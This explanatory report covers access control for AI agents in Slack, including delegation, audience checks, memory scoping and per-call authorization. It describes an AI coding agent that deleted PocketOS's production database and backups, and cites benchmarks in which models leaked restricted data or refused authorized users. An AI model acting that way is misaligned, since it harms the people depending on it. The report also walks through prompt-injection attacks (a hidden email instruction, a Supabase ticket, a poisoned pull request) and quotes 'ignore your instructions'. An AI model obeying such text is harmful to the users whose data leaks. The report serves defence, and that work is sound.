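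Anthropic's personal connectors partly address the company's own objection. While Claude works on one person's task, requests from colleagues in the thread run with the channel's access and cannot use that person's connectors. Claude receives the colleagues' messages as information about the task and is designed not to follow them as instructions. The limit on connector access is much firmer than the limit on colleagues' influence, which depends on Claude interpreting their messages correctly.

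### Work that runs when nobody is there

Anthropic's other objection is that agents increasingly work without anyone present. They respond to events and run scheduled tasks, such as a nightly check for failed payments, after the person who asked has logged off.

Girouard would run such a job under the agent's own identity. Claude Tag does much the same, running scheduled tasks with the channel's access and never with anyone's personal connectors. In Mattermost, an agent mentioned by a bot makes no tool calls by default. If an administrator's integration opts in, the agent can use only tools that administrators have approved to run everywhere without a prompt.

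A system can also act for a named person who is absent. Keycard's documentation describes an application that proves its own identity, names the user in a "substitute-user token" and receives a credential as if that user had made the request. The user must have authorized the application beforehand. This suits a task done for one person, such as a morning summary of their calendar.

Using the requester's own permissions works much less well for a team's payment check, because a check that runs as Priya has the same problems as an agent that runs on her account. Running the check from the agent's own account, with access only to what the check needs, avoids those problems.

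### Whether Slack prevents people from signing in

OpenAI's reason for using shared connections is a more practical objection: Slack cannot pause a run to authenticate each person.

Slack requires a program to acknowledge an event within three seconds, but the work itself can take longer. The program can send the requester a private consent link, then either resume the saved request once they consent or ask them to repeat it. Keycard's agent sends such a link by direct message, CNOE's bot blocks people until they have linked their accounts, and Claude Tag asks for consent in a private prompt in the thread. Once a person has consented, most of their later requests need no interruption.

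OpenAI's explanation therefore describes a limit of its own product, not of every agent in Slack. OpenAI's *Build an AI teammate for Slack*, a guide for developers who build their own bot, gives a different reason for sharing, which is that an optional shared credential store saves each person from having to authorize every app. A team can decide whether the saved work justifies the wider access.

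### Counting the setup and the grants

Suppose 40 people use an agent connected to three systems. With a shared identity, an administrator sets up three grants. With per-user delegation, each person links their Slack account and authorizes all three systems, which makes 40 links and 120 grants. In general, n people and m systems need m grants under a shared identity, and n links plus up to n × m grants under per-user delegation.

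If each link or grant took two minutes, the 160 steps would take 320 minutes, or eight minutes per person. That is not long, but it would delay people just when they first want an answer. Connecting a fourth system later would take one more grant with a shared identity and 40 more with per-user delegation. Every new employee would also have to do the setup.

The developer also has more to maintain. According to the freeCodeCamp tutorial, every app has its own registration, scope names, token lifetime and refresh behavior. With Keycard's way of building the tool list, the agent requests a token for each configured system whenever someone asks a question, so an agent with ten systems makes ten requests before the model starts.

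Some people will have no account in a connected system, and the company may want them to have no access to it. If the company does want them to have access, Keycard can store a list of who may use a shared service account and check it before each use. But someone has to keep that list accurate. Keycard's *Build a Slack agent* warns that a copy of another system's permissions becomes outdated as soon as the originals change, which also applies to a list kept in Keycard if it is meant to match permissions recorded elsewhere.

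When an employee leaves, the company has to disable their accounts and stop the token service from issuing new tokens. Tokens already issued may keep working. Jones and colleagues note that an exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, so revoking the old token does not necessarily revoke the new one. With a one-minute lifetime, any remaining token expires within a minute of the service issuing its last one.

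Converting an existing agent takes more work than building delegation in from the start. Girouard describes a customer with close to 1,000 agents that all use fixed tokens. The customer would have to find every shared credential, change every request path and rebuild the audit trail. Girouard recommends building new agents from the start to use their own identity for scheduled work and the requester's identity for requests. Keycard would benefit from that advice, but a team can test it with little effort by adding delegation to its most sensitive system first.

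Before launch, the team should test the mapping with several real accounts. CopilotKit's *Identity and Memory* recommends sending messages from two people in the same conversation, checking that the software tells them apart, and then testing with someone who has no linked account. For a Slack agent, the two people should have different permissions in the connected system. If both can get the same restricted record, or both appear in the log under one account, the agent is still sharing access somewhere.

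### The combined rule

Per-user delegation prevents people from using the agent to gain access they don't already have. But it can give the agent far more access than its job requires, because each call can reach more when the requester has more access. The combined rule limits both problems by allowing a call only if it is within both the agent's scope and the requester's permissions.

Suppose the agent's job requires three warehouse tables: orders, shipments and invoices. A finance analyst can read invoices and payroll. The rule determines what the agent can read when the analyst asks:

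| Rule | Tables the agent can read |
|---|---|
| The agent's own permissions | Orders, shipments, invoices |
| The analyst's permissions | Invoices, payroll |
| Both must allow it | Invoices |
| Either may allow it | Orders, shipments, invoices, payroll |

The combined rule allows A ∩ U(p), the resources that both the agent (A) and the requester (U(p)) can access. The analyst can read payroll but not orders, and the agent's account can read orders but not payroll, so the agent can read neither for the analyst, even if it is misled.

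The last row, A ∪ U(p), describes Claude Tag if the channel has a warehouse connector and the analyst allows Claude to use a personal one. Claude can then use both accounts for the analyst's task. Each account's limits still apply, but they don't restrict what Claude can reach through the other account.

Some products already apply the combined rule. When someone authorizes their own connection between Slack and Salesforce, their access is limited by the connected app's scopes or their own Salesforce permissions, whichever is more restrictive. GitHub limits user-to-server tokens in the same way. Keycard also evaluates the agent, the person and the target system together before it issues a token.

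A system can check two permissions without applying this rule. CNOE's gateway checks whether the person may use the agent and whether the agent may call the tool, and it refuses the call if either permission is missing. Tom could pass both checks without having access to the payments repository, so the connected system, or another check in front of it, still has to compare Tom's permissions with the data he requests.

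The combined rule also makes the agent less useful to a group whose members have different permissions. A designer with no GitHub access cannot get answers about code from it, even if the company would be happy to share them. When a call fails, someone may have to check two sets of permissions to find out why. Scheduled work has no requester to check, so it needs a separate rule, such as using only the agent's own narrow account.

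### Anthropic's planned checks

In June 2026, Anthropic announced plans to add a combined check to Claude Tag for organizations with complex clearance rules. Claude would act only when both the channel's settings and the requester's own permissions allowed it. Anthropic also planned one-time credential grants, which would let a user approve a single sensitive action without permanently widening the agent's access. In August, the Cloud Security Alliance listed both features as announced but not yet shipped.

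Neither the combined check nor one-time grants appear to have shipped by early December 2026. Anthropic's current documentation says that what Claude can do in a channel "never changes based on who asked", which rules out a combined check on the channel's connectors. The evidence that one-time grants haven't shipped is weaker. Anthropic's *Release notes* don't list them up to November 12, but the notes also omit personal connectors in channels, which did ship.

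When a person approves the prompt for a personal connector, Claude can use that person's existing account for the task. This resembles a one-time grant, but it does not temporarily add a permission to the agent's account, and a saved choice can apply to many later tasks.

A company that wants the requester's permissions to govern warehouse queries in Claude Tag can leave the warehouse out of the channel's access and rely on personal connectors instead. The marketer could then get signup figures only if her own account could read them. Scheduled warehouse reports would no longer run in that channel and would need a separate one with its own account.

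## Keeping answers from people in the channel who should not see them

If Claude gets the signup figure through the marketer's own account, the data warehouse checks only her permissions. Claude then posts the figure in a thread the whole channel can read. Per-user delegation determines whether Claude may fetch the data for her, but the company still has to decide who may see the answer.

Girouard reports this gap in Keycard's reference agent. The agent gets a token for each read from a connected system, but it posts in Slack with the bot token from its installation, without requesting Keycard's authorization for the message.

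### A salary figure and three readers

Suppose a private channel about next year's budget has three members. Nadia manages HR, Ben is a finance analyst, and Chloe is a designer. The HR system lets Nadia and Ben look up anyone's pay, but Chloe can see only her own. Nadia asks the agent what Daniel, another designer, earns. The agent looks it up with her permissions and posts the answer, $90,000.

In the notation used earlier, the pair (a, b) is in R if a may access b. Let M be the set of people in the channel. The two decisions are then:

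Fetch: (Nadia, Daniel's salary) ∈ R

Publish: (m, Daniel's salary) ∈ R for every m in M

The first line holds and the second fails, because Chloe is in M.

| Who asks | Does the HR system allow the lookup? | Who wrongly learns the salary |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia | Yes | Chloe |
| Ben | Yes | Chloe |
| Chloe | No | Nobody |

Excess access is 0 in every row, because Chloe learns the salary from someone else's answer and not by asking.

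### The audience check

An audience check tests, before an answer goes out, whether everyone who will see it may see it. A program could run one like this:

1. List every record the model read for the answer, including any that the answer does not mention.
2. Ask Slack for the current members of the channel where the answer will appear.
3. Find each member's account in the system that each record came from.
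4. Ask that system whether the account may open the record.
5. Post the answer if every test passes. Otherwise, remove the restricted part or send the answer to the requester in a direct message.

Girouard outlines the core of this procedure, which is to fetch the channel's members, test each one, and reply by direct message instead if anyone fails. The other steps provide what those tests need.

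In Nadia's channel, Chloe fails the test, so the agent sends Nadia the figure privately. Redaction would leave nothing useful in a one-line reply, but it could work for a long budget summary with one salary in it. If the agent fetched the data under a shared identity, the program also has to test the requester before sending a direct message, because the HR system never checked the requester's access.

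The number of tests grows with both the number of people in the channel and the number of documents used in the answer. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as a grid of N recipients and K pieces of private information, in which one wrong cell is a leak. In a channel with 40 members, an answer based on six documents needs 240 tests. A program can run fewer if the source grants access to groups and everyone in the channel belongs to the same one.

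Whether an answer reaches people who should not see it depends on who is in the channel where it is posted, which may not be the channel where the request was made. Anthropic gives the example of someone in an engineering channel asking Claude to post a summary in the announcements channel. Claude adds a line to the post that links to the original thread and names the person who asked. The line makes the post easier to trace but does not limit who can read it.

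### What makes the check hard

Slack lets people who join a channel read its history. Suppose Nadia asks about Daniel's pay on Monday, before Chloe has joined. Nadia and Ben both pass the check, so the agent posts the salary. Chloe joins on Thursday and reads it. The program could repeat the check whenever someone joins and delete any answer the new member isn't allowed to see, but then Nadia and Ben would lose it too. In a public channel, the check should cover every full member of the workspace from the start, since any of them can join.

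Permissions in the source system can also change after the agent posts an answer. If Ben moves from finance to sales, the HR system stops showing him salaries, but he can still read the ones posted in the thread. For sensitive records, the agent can post a link to the HR record instead of the figure. The HR system then checks each reader's permissions when they open the link, even if they joined the channel later.

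Summaries raise a different problem, because an answer can reveal a record without quoting it. Suppose Nadia asks for the average pay of the company's three designers, and the agent answers $84,000. Chloe earns $80,000, and her colleague Sofia has told her that she earns $82,000. Chloe can work out the rest:

3 × 84,000 − 80,000 − 82,000 = 90,000

A strict check would treat the average as if it contained all three salaries and keep it out of the channel. If the company wants to allow averages, someone has to decide how many people an average must cover.

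The list of records also has to include what the model read earlier in the thread. Claude Tag keeps a transcript of everything Claude read and said in a thread so that it can resume work when someone replies. A later answer may therefore draw on a document Claude fetched for an earlier question, even if the new question needed no lookup.

Some people in the channel may have no account in the system an answer comes from. Tom, the contractor, has no GitHub account, so the program can't look up his permissions there. Treating him as having no permission is safe, but then the program can't post any answer about private code while he is in the channel. If the company is happy for him to read those answers, someone has to record that decision where the program can find it.

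An audience check needs more account links than per-user delegation because every reader must have one, including people who never use the agent. It also needs a way to look up Chloe's access in the HR system while handling Nadia's request, which Nadia's token may not allow.

### What products do so far

In August 2026, Girouard wrote that Keycard had not built a complete audience check. Girouard had not seen any vendor demonstrate one while people joined and left the channel, and advised buyers to ask for a demonstration from any vendor that claims to have one. In a good demonstration, the vendor would add someone to the channel who lacks access to the data, after the agent has fetched the data but before it posts the answer.

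For work that uses personal connectors, Claude Tag relies instead on the requester's review. Nadia would see the salary first and could keep it from Chloe. This depends on Nadia remembering who is in the channel, which is easy with three members and much harder with 300.

If Nadia chooses not to review every result, Claude checks each one for sensitive content, such as pay and HR records, health information, customer data and secret keys, and holds only the results it flags. Anthropic warns that this check does not test whether other people in the channel have the same access as the requester. It would probably hold Daniel's salary even in a channel where everyone works in HR, and it could let through an ordinary-looking document that half the channel cannot open.

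On the Enterprise plan, an administrator can require the requester to review every message that uses personal connectors. The Team plan doesn't have this setting, so each member decides whether to review theirs. On either plan, an Owner can add topics, such as board meeting notes, to the sensitive-content check.

A reviewer should also look for the data outside the posted reply. In July 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works* described each result as ending with a link to the full record of the work, including every tool call. Anyone in the channel could open that record, so checking only the posted text would have missed whatever the tools had returned. Now, when Claude uses someone's personal connectors, only that person can open the detailed session.

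### Checking before the model reads anything

Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue for checking access earlier. Under their rule, participant-aware access control, an AI system may use content only if everyone involved in the interaction may see it. In a Slack channel, the program would check that every member may see a document before giving it to the model.

The Microsoft researchers use an email attack to explain why checking the finished text is too late. Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction in the message telling her assistant to look up Project X's revenue in millions and propose that number as the date. When Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply, it finds that the revenue is $7 million and writes, "how about 7th May?" Alice sees nothing wrong and sends it, and Bob learns the revenue.

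A filter that searches the reply for financial data would miss the leak because it would find only a date. The audience check would catch it if the check's list of records includes the revenue document. The participant-aware rule would withhold the document from the assistant because Bob is not allowed to read it, so the assistant could not encode its contents in the reply.

For a channel with members p₁ to pₙ, the agent may use only the resources in

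A ∩ U(p₁) ∩ U(p₂) ∩ … ∩ U(pₙ)

This extends the combined rule, A ∩ U(p), from the requester to everyone who will read the answer. A is what the agent itself can reach, and U(p) is what person p can reach.

Bhatt and colleagues call the guarantee deterministic. It does not depend on the model recognizing an attack, since the model cannot reveal a document it never received. The rule also deals with the averaging problem, because every reader may already open every source and could have worked out the summary themselves. However, the guarantee depends on accurate permission lists, and Bhatt and colleagues leave incorrect and changing lists to future work. It also covers only the people in the channel when the agent answers, not anyone who joins later.

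The drawback is that one person's lack of access limits everyone in the channel. If someone without access to the engineers' private code joined their channel, the engineers could no longer ask the agent about that code there. They would have to ask in direct messages, where colleagues could not correct or build on the answers.

Bhatt and colleagues allow an exception if the person who asked explicitly consents to the disclosure. An agent that acts without review has to leave the content out. The exception makes sense in an office, where an HR manager may have good reason to tell a colleague a salary that the colleague cannot look up. But Alice approved the draft, which shows how little reviewing the text can achieve. A useful consent prompt would show that the draft draws on the Project X revenue report and that Bob cannot open that report.

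Microsoft has put part of this framework into a product, Copilot Tuning, which lets a company train a model on its own documents. People can use the resulting model only if they have permission to read every document it was trained on. This creates the same trade-off, because a model for the whole company can learn only from documents that everyone can open, which may exclude much of what would make it useful. Copilot Tuning applies the rule to training, not to answers in a group chat, so it offers little evidence of how the rule would work in a busy channel.

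A company can approximate the rule by giving the channel's account access only to what every channel member may already see. In June 2026, Anthropic similarly advised running broad, low-risk tools in shared channels and keeping personal or team-specific ones in direct messages.

### Leaving the judgement to the model

Three groups of researchers have tested models in simulated workplaces, and the results give little reason to trust a model to keep restricted data secret. Giving the model the data and telling it who may see what would be much simpler, but it would depend on that trust.

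*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models as gatekeepers. Each of 216 scenarios gave the model a protected resource, such as a salary database, and a list of the people allowed to see it. The model's instructions were to give those people the full content and refuse everyone else. Another model played the users over several rounds. In some scenarios, users without permission falsely claimed to have it, applied pressure or used role-play.

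The privacy score is the percentage of unauthorized people to whom the model disclosed no restricted information. The utility score is the percentage of authorized people who received what they asked for.

| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |

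GPT-5.6 Sol kept almost every secret but failed about four in ten people who were entitled to an answer. GLM-5.3, a model with downloadable weights, came closest to doing both well, but it still failed to protect the data from about one in 50 people without permission.

Privacy scores also tended to fall as a conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 in the first round and 91.1 by the tenth. A reviewer who sees an agent refuse one forbidden question therefore learns little about how it will behave in a long thread.

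Other people's presence had no consistent effect on how well models protected the data. Yang and colleagues reran the scenarios for four models with the attacker as the only person speaking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better in that version, scoring 89.6 compared with 78.3 when other people were present. GPT-5.2 did much worse, scoring 68.1 compared with 100. A company cannot assume that a model will behave the same way in a group as it does with one user.

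In the simulation, as in a Slack channel, several people with different permissions use one agent. But the simulated agent replies to each user privately, so telling the HR director the salary total counts as a success even if an engineer is also taking part. In a Slack channel, the engineer would read the same message. The model also receives an exact list of who may see the resource, which a real agent may not have.

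#### Moving the decision out of the model

*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) uses the same 216 scenarios to test enforcing the permissions with ordinary code. The code works out what each user may see before any model runs. A model then plans how to respond to each user, and separate model calls write the replies, so one person's messages cannot influence another's answer. Finally, the code searches each reply for protected text that the recipient may not see and, if it finds any, replaces the reply with a fixed refusal.

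| Model | Privacy, model alone | Privacy, with the program | Utility, model alone | Utility, with the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.926 | 1.000 | 0.597 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.715 | 0.992 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.940 | 1.000 | 0.697 | 0.991 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.257 | 0.589 |

The perfect privacy scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the final check and the privacy score both search for known secret strings, ignoring capitalization. The check would already have blocked any leak that the score could count. Both would miss Bob's meeting on 7 May, as well as Daniel's pay if a reply gave it as "ninety thousand" and the list of secrets contained only "$90,000".

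The utility scores are better evidence for the design. DeepSeek gave authorized people what they asked for far more often when it answered each person separately. But its replies before the final check scored only 0.932 for privacy, so separating the conversations was not enough to prevent leaks.

The program makes at least one model call per user in each round, so it uses many more tokens than the single-model version. With DeepSeek, it still finished 11% faster, because the calls ran in parallel and each had less text to process. In Slack, this design would amount to sending separate direct messages, so it does not show how to write one answer that is safe for 40 readers.

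#### One reply to a whole group

MuPPET comes closer to that situation. Ruzzetti and colleagues generated 562 workplace group chats set in teams of 20 people. In each chat, an assistant speaks for one member and has notes that mix private facts about that person with useful preferences. The chat ends with a question for the assistant, and the whole group sees the reply. A colleague might ask about the member's availability, and the notes might include a health condition that rules out late shifts. A good reply gives the availability without mentioning the condition. Another model judged whether each reply leaked something private and whether it was useful.

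The researchers isolated the effect of the group by comparing each chat with a version in which only one person would see the reply. In both versions, the assistant had a note identifying who should not receive the sensitive information. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked it in 9.9% of the one-to-one cases and 23.5% of the group cases. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 14.2% and 26.7%. Llama 3.1 8B was the only one of the seven models that leaked less in the group, and the difference was slight.

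Without the note, leaks were more common. Ruzzetti and colleagues then tried adding privacy instructions to the prompt:

| Instructions | Gemini 2.5 Pro: leaks | Gemini 2.5 Pro: useful replies | GPT-5.5: leaks | GPT-5.5: useful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy instructions | 39.1% | 74.9% | 49.0% | 82.0% |
| Strictest general instructions | 9.2% | 65.8% | 9.3% | 65.8% |
| Step-by-step privacy reasoning | 17.9% | 73.7% | 12.9% | 71.9% |

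The instructions helped a lot, but even with the strictest ones, there was about one leak in every 11 replies. They also made the replies less useful. The five smaller models improved less under the strictest instructions and still leaked in more than half the chats. This matters to companies that run a small model on their own machines to protect their data.

The researchers also asked the models simpler questions about the same chats, such as who was taking part and whether the whole group should learn a fact. The Llama models often misidentified the participants. The strongest models more often misjudged what was appropriate to share with the whole group, or answered every question correctly and still leaked the information. Asking an agent whether it would reveal a salary is therefore a poor way to predict what it will do in a chat.

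A MuPPET assistant is more like Claude using someone's personal connectors than an agent with a shared service account. It holds one person's private information, and it has to judge what is socially appropriate because it has no permission list to consult. The chats are synthetic, and the scoring counts any disclosure of the private facts as a leak, although a real person might be happy to share some of them. The exact rates would probably differ in a real channel. The gap between private and group replies is still a good reason to use code, not the model, to control which data may go into a shared answer, and to leave the wording to the model.

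### Memory as a second route

An agent that remembers things can pass information on long after the original thread has gone quiet. Claude Tag keeps notes on matters such as a team's conventions and decisions. People can tell it what to remember, and it also saves facts on its own. According to Anthropic, it organizes the notes by place and not by person:

| Where Claude is working | What it can save | Where it reads the notes later |
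|---|---|---|
| Public channel | Notes for that channel, or notes for the workspace | Channel notes in that channel, workspace notes in every channel |
| Private channel | Notes for that channel only | That channel |
| One-to-one direct message | Notes for that conversation | That conversation |

The restriction on private channels stops Claude from saving Daniel's salary in the budget channel and repeating it across the workspace. But everyone in the channel can still access the notes. The HR system's permissions don't apply to them, so if Claude has saved the salary, Chloe can join on Thursday and ask Claude what it remembers.

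Making a private channel public also exposes the notes Claude saved while it was private. As of December 2026, those notes stay with the channel, and Claude keeps reading them there. In July, Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* described the opposite, with new sessions no longer reading those notes after the change. An administrator who relies on the old rule could expose them by changing one Slack setting. Making a public channel private does not remove workspace notes that Claude has already saved from it, so an Owner has to delete them.

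Deleting a Slack message may not undo a mistake either. Claude gets no notification when someone deletes a reply, and the session transcript keeps the text. People can ask Claude to read transcripts of earlier sessions in the same channel, so it might repeat a salary that someone deleted from the thread. After a leak, an Owner should also check the channel's notes for the salary and remove it.

Shared memory can lead to wrong answers even when everyone is allowed to see everything in it. Suppose the finance team mentions in a public channel that "revenue" means sales minus refunds, and Claude saves this as a workspace note. In another channel, a sales manager asks for last month's revenue, meaning the total before refunds. Sales were $500,000 and refunds were $40,000, so Claude answers $460,000. Nobody has seen anything restricted, so an audience check would pass, but the manager has the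 wrong number and no reason to suspect it.

*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes unintentional cross-user contamination, in which an agent reuses information that is valid for one user and silently makes the result worse for another. No one has to plant the information on purpose.

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were designed for one person but came to involve others. It describes how information and permissions set up for one user can extend to other people, including by exposing stored data to them. Claude Tag does not tie its channel memory to one person, but its workspace notes still rely on the assumption that a convention from one team suits the others.

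A team can reduce the problem by telling Claude to remember a definition "for this channel" and by including the team's name in the note. Asking Claude to state which definition it used whenever it reports a figure also helps. Anthropic suggests scheduling a weekly review in which Claude drops notes that no longer apply. Someone from the team should read the remaining notes, because Claude may miss that two departments use the same word differently.

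A reviewer can use a harmless invented fact to test how far an agent's memory reaches. They can create a private channel, tell the agent to remember that the spring project is called Heron, and then ask for the project's name from a public channel and from a direct message. Next, the reviewer adds a colleague to the private channel and has them ask in a new thread. Finally, the reviewer makes the channel public and asks again. Under Claude Tag's current rules, Claude should give the name only in the original channel, including to the new colleague, and should still give it there after the channel becomes public.

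## Limiting the damage from a misled agent or a stolen credential

Text that an agent reads can change what it does next. For example, a customer might add a line to a support ticket asking for other customers' details to be included in the summary. The model may treat that line as part of its task, and any call it then makes runs with the agent's authority. Surapani and colleagues therefore describe prompt injection as a way around authorization, because someone with no permissions can use those of the person whose request the agent is working on.

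In Slack, hostile instructions can reach the agent through the thread or anything a tool returns. Limiting who may mention the agent does not stop it from reading other people's posts, or tickets, pull requests and web pages written by outsiders. OpenClaw warns that even an agent with one trusted user can find hostile instructions in emails, attachments and logs, and that nobody has solved the problem.

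In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) propose a strict test, which is to assume that an attacker controls everything the model outputs and then ask what the agent can still do. Conditions are usually less hostile than this, but the test is practical because a reviewer can check the agent's permissions, while nobody can predict how a model will respond to every possible wording.

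### What the same text can reach

Suppose an outside contributor hides an instruction in a pull request, asking the agent to search private code for passwords and include them in its answer. In the 40-person channel, the agent could search 120 repositories with its builder's account, 30 with an engineer's own permissions, and six with the dedicated account.

With the builder's account or the dedicated one, it makes no difference who sets off the instruction. With per-user delegation it does, so the contributor may only have to wait. If five people with different access ask about the pull request during a week, the instruction gets five chances. Over the week, it could reach

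U(p₁) ∪ U(p₂) ∪ … ∪ U(p₅)

where U(p) is again what person p can reach without the agent. The total can grow with every new requester. Under the combined rule, A ∩ U(p), it can never exceed A, the agent's own six repositories.

The choice of account matters even more for changes. Many engineers can merge code, so an agent with an engineer's full permissions can too. An agent using a dedicated account with only read access cannot merge code, regardless of who asks or what the pull request contains.

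### Two cases in which an agent made the call

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) discusses a demonstration by a team at General Analysis. Supabase provides databases, and its software connects them to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving agents tools. In the demonstration, a developer asks a coding agent to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains instructions that lead the agent to copy private data somewhere the ticket's writer can read it.

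A Supabase database can limit each user to certain rows. According to General Analysis, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, the agent used an account that bypasses those limits. Supabase objects that its MCP software does not bypass them, but acknowledges that the agent ran with higher privilege. Both claims can be true, because the limits still applied to ordinary users and the agent was not running as one. Supabase wrote in September 2025 that no customer had reported a leak of this kind, so the case shows that such a leak could happen but not how often it does.

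Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. A Slack agent that reads tickets and a data warehouse already has the first two. It may also have the third, for example through guests in the channel, web access, or permission to reply to customers. If none of these is present, an outsider who misleads the agent has no obvious way to get the data, though a colleague in the channel still does.

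No attacker misled the agent in the other case, the nine-second deletion that Jarmak recounts. This appears to be an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, which runs a rental management platform. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting a routine task and reports a 30-hour outage.

The token used in the deletion had far broader permissions than its purpose required. Crane of PocketOS, quoted in heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, said the company created it only to add and remove web domains at Railway, its hosting provider. The token also allowed destructive operations, and Crane said Railway's setup process gave no warning of this. Trying to delete an empty test volume with the token would have revealed the problem.

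Jarmak wrote that nobody could recover the backups. But Railway later told Business Insider that it had recovered the data, according to VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*. PocketOS's customers still lost access to reservations and records while the company worked on the recovery.

### Choosing tools does not authorize calls

Giving the agent fewer tools would have helped PocketOS, because managing domains does not require a tool that deletes storage. It helps less when the job needs a powerful tool. An agent that handles refunds must be able to issue them, so the danger lies in how much it refunds and to whom.

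*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes a capability gate, which determines the tools the model can choose from, from per-call authorization, which determines whether a specific call with its exact arguments may go ahead. Many programs also check the format of the arguments, but an attacker's account number can pass that check.

In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic published an audit of three agent-building tools. LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex are general frameworks, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to Stripe's payment services. The audit examined whether each one, by default, checks a tool call's argument values against a policy before running the call, and refuses to run it if the check fails.

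| Software | What it checks by default | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | That the tool exists and, usually, that the arguments have the right format | Whether the values are allowed |
| LlamaIndex | That a tool with that name exists | Whether the values are allowed |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | That the action is on a fixed list and within the key's scope | Whether this amount, customer or payment is allowed |

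None of them has the value check by default. Developers can add one, and LangChain also has optional software for human approval. LangChain's callbacks, which run a developer's code around each call, can record a call but do not reliably stop it. Mellafe Zuvic presents the gap as a design choice developers need to know about, not a hidden flaw. The audit covers particular versions of the public code and excludes any checks Stripe's servers may make.

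Dantuluri and Sundi independently reached the same conclusion about LangGraph. They ran it with a scripted agent in place of a model, and calls outside the agent's task went through. They also read the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found no built-in check there either.

### How often models attempt a forbidden call

The missing check matters only if models propose calls it would stop. Mellafe Zuvic tested 27 models with text that presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. A model failed a trial if it attempted an unauthorized call or revealed a planted marker. A sandbox kept every action from having real effects, so the results are rates of attempts, not of successful attacks.

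The 12 cheaper models averaged 0.603, or about 60 failures in 100 trials, while the 15 flagship models averaged 0.189. This is a reason to be careful with a small model in a busy Slack channel, where its low price is most attractive. But individual models varied widely. Among the flagships, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0 and GLM-5.2 scored 0.087, while some others scored high. Anyone choosing a model therefore needs that model's own result, and the test does not cover models released since June.

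In a separate comparison, Mellafe Zuvic measured how much the wording of the malicious text matters:

| Model | Crude instruction | Instruction presented as part of the task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.283 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.000 | 0.571 |
| Mistral Large | 0.027 | 0.459 |

A team that tests its agent by pasting "ignore your instructions" into a ticket could therefore get a reassuring result from a model that fails more than half the time against better wording. All the trials used one author's scenarios, one way of delivering the text, and single-turn conversations, so failure rates may differ in a long Slack thread.

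### One refund and its policy

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a small program that sits between the model and the tools. It makes its decision with ordinary code and puts each proposed call through five stages. Suppose Omar, who works in customer support, asks the agent in Slack to refund a $40 lamp that arrived broken. The agent reads the customer's ticket, then proposes a call. A policy for this refund could look like this:

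| Stage | Rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | The agent may use only "read ticket" and "issue refund" |
| Authorization | The payment must be number 1042, and the money must go to the original card |
| Money ceiling | The amount must be a real number from 0 to 100 dollars |
| Idempotency | The program must supply a key that identifies this refund, so that the payment system can recognize a repeat |
| Default deny | Anything else fails, including a call that causes an error in the check |

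If the model proposes $40 to the original card for payment 1042, the call passes. If text in the ticket has misled the model, these calls are possible too:

| Proposed call | Decision |
|---|---|
| $40 to a different account | Refused at authorization |
| $900 to the original card | Refused at the money ceiling |
| Delete the customer's record | Refused at scope |
| $90 to the original card | Allowed |

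The last call would overpay the customer by $50. A fixed ceiling cannot catch it, because $90 is a normal refund for some other product. The company could add a rule that compares the amount with what the customer paid and has not yet got back:

amount ≤ min(100, paid − already refunded) = min(100, 40 − 0) = 40

The policy also has to come from a source the attacker cannot influence. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of it come from a model's output and that it stay fixed for the whole conversation. In Slack, the model normally interprets the request. If the model picked the payment number and the program copied it into the policy, misleading text could change both the number and the policy. Omar could instead choose the ticket in a form, and ordinary code could look up the payment in the billing system.

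### What ScopeGate's tests cover

Mellafe Zuvic first ran a forbidden change of payout account through LangChain's normal process, against a simulated shop, and the change succeeded. ScopeGate refused the identical call because the new account was not on the approved list.

The next test used 48 fixed attempts to get past the check, such as misspelled tool names, invisible characters in account numbers and strange values for money. ScopeGate blocked all 48. The test had exposed an error in an earlier version, which accepted "not a number", a value computers use for undefined results, as an amount below the ceiling. The current rule therefore requires a real number within the range.

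In an adaptive test, GLM-5.2 played the attacker, making 40 attempts and seeing the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorized calls and allowed the two harmless ones. The other nine attempts were malformed. This is good evidence that simple tricks fail, but a stronger attacker, or one with more attempts, could still find a way through.

There is less evidence on how ScopeGate handles valid requests. It refused none of ten harmless calls in the main control test, but a check that wrongly refused one valid call in ten would still make no errors in ten trials about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A company with many kinds of refund should first test the policy on its own past cases.

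**ScopeGate's decision does not depend on who asked.** Mellafe Zuvic defines per-call authorization as depending on the person and the session, but the published algorithm uses the session only to look for the idempotency key. The decision would be the same if Tom, the contractor, requested the refund instead of Omar. For a Slack agent, the program should also take the sender's ID from Slack's signed event and check it against a list of people who may issue refunds.

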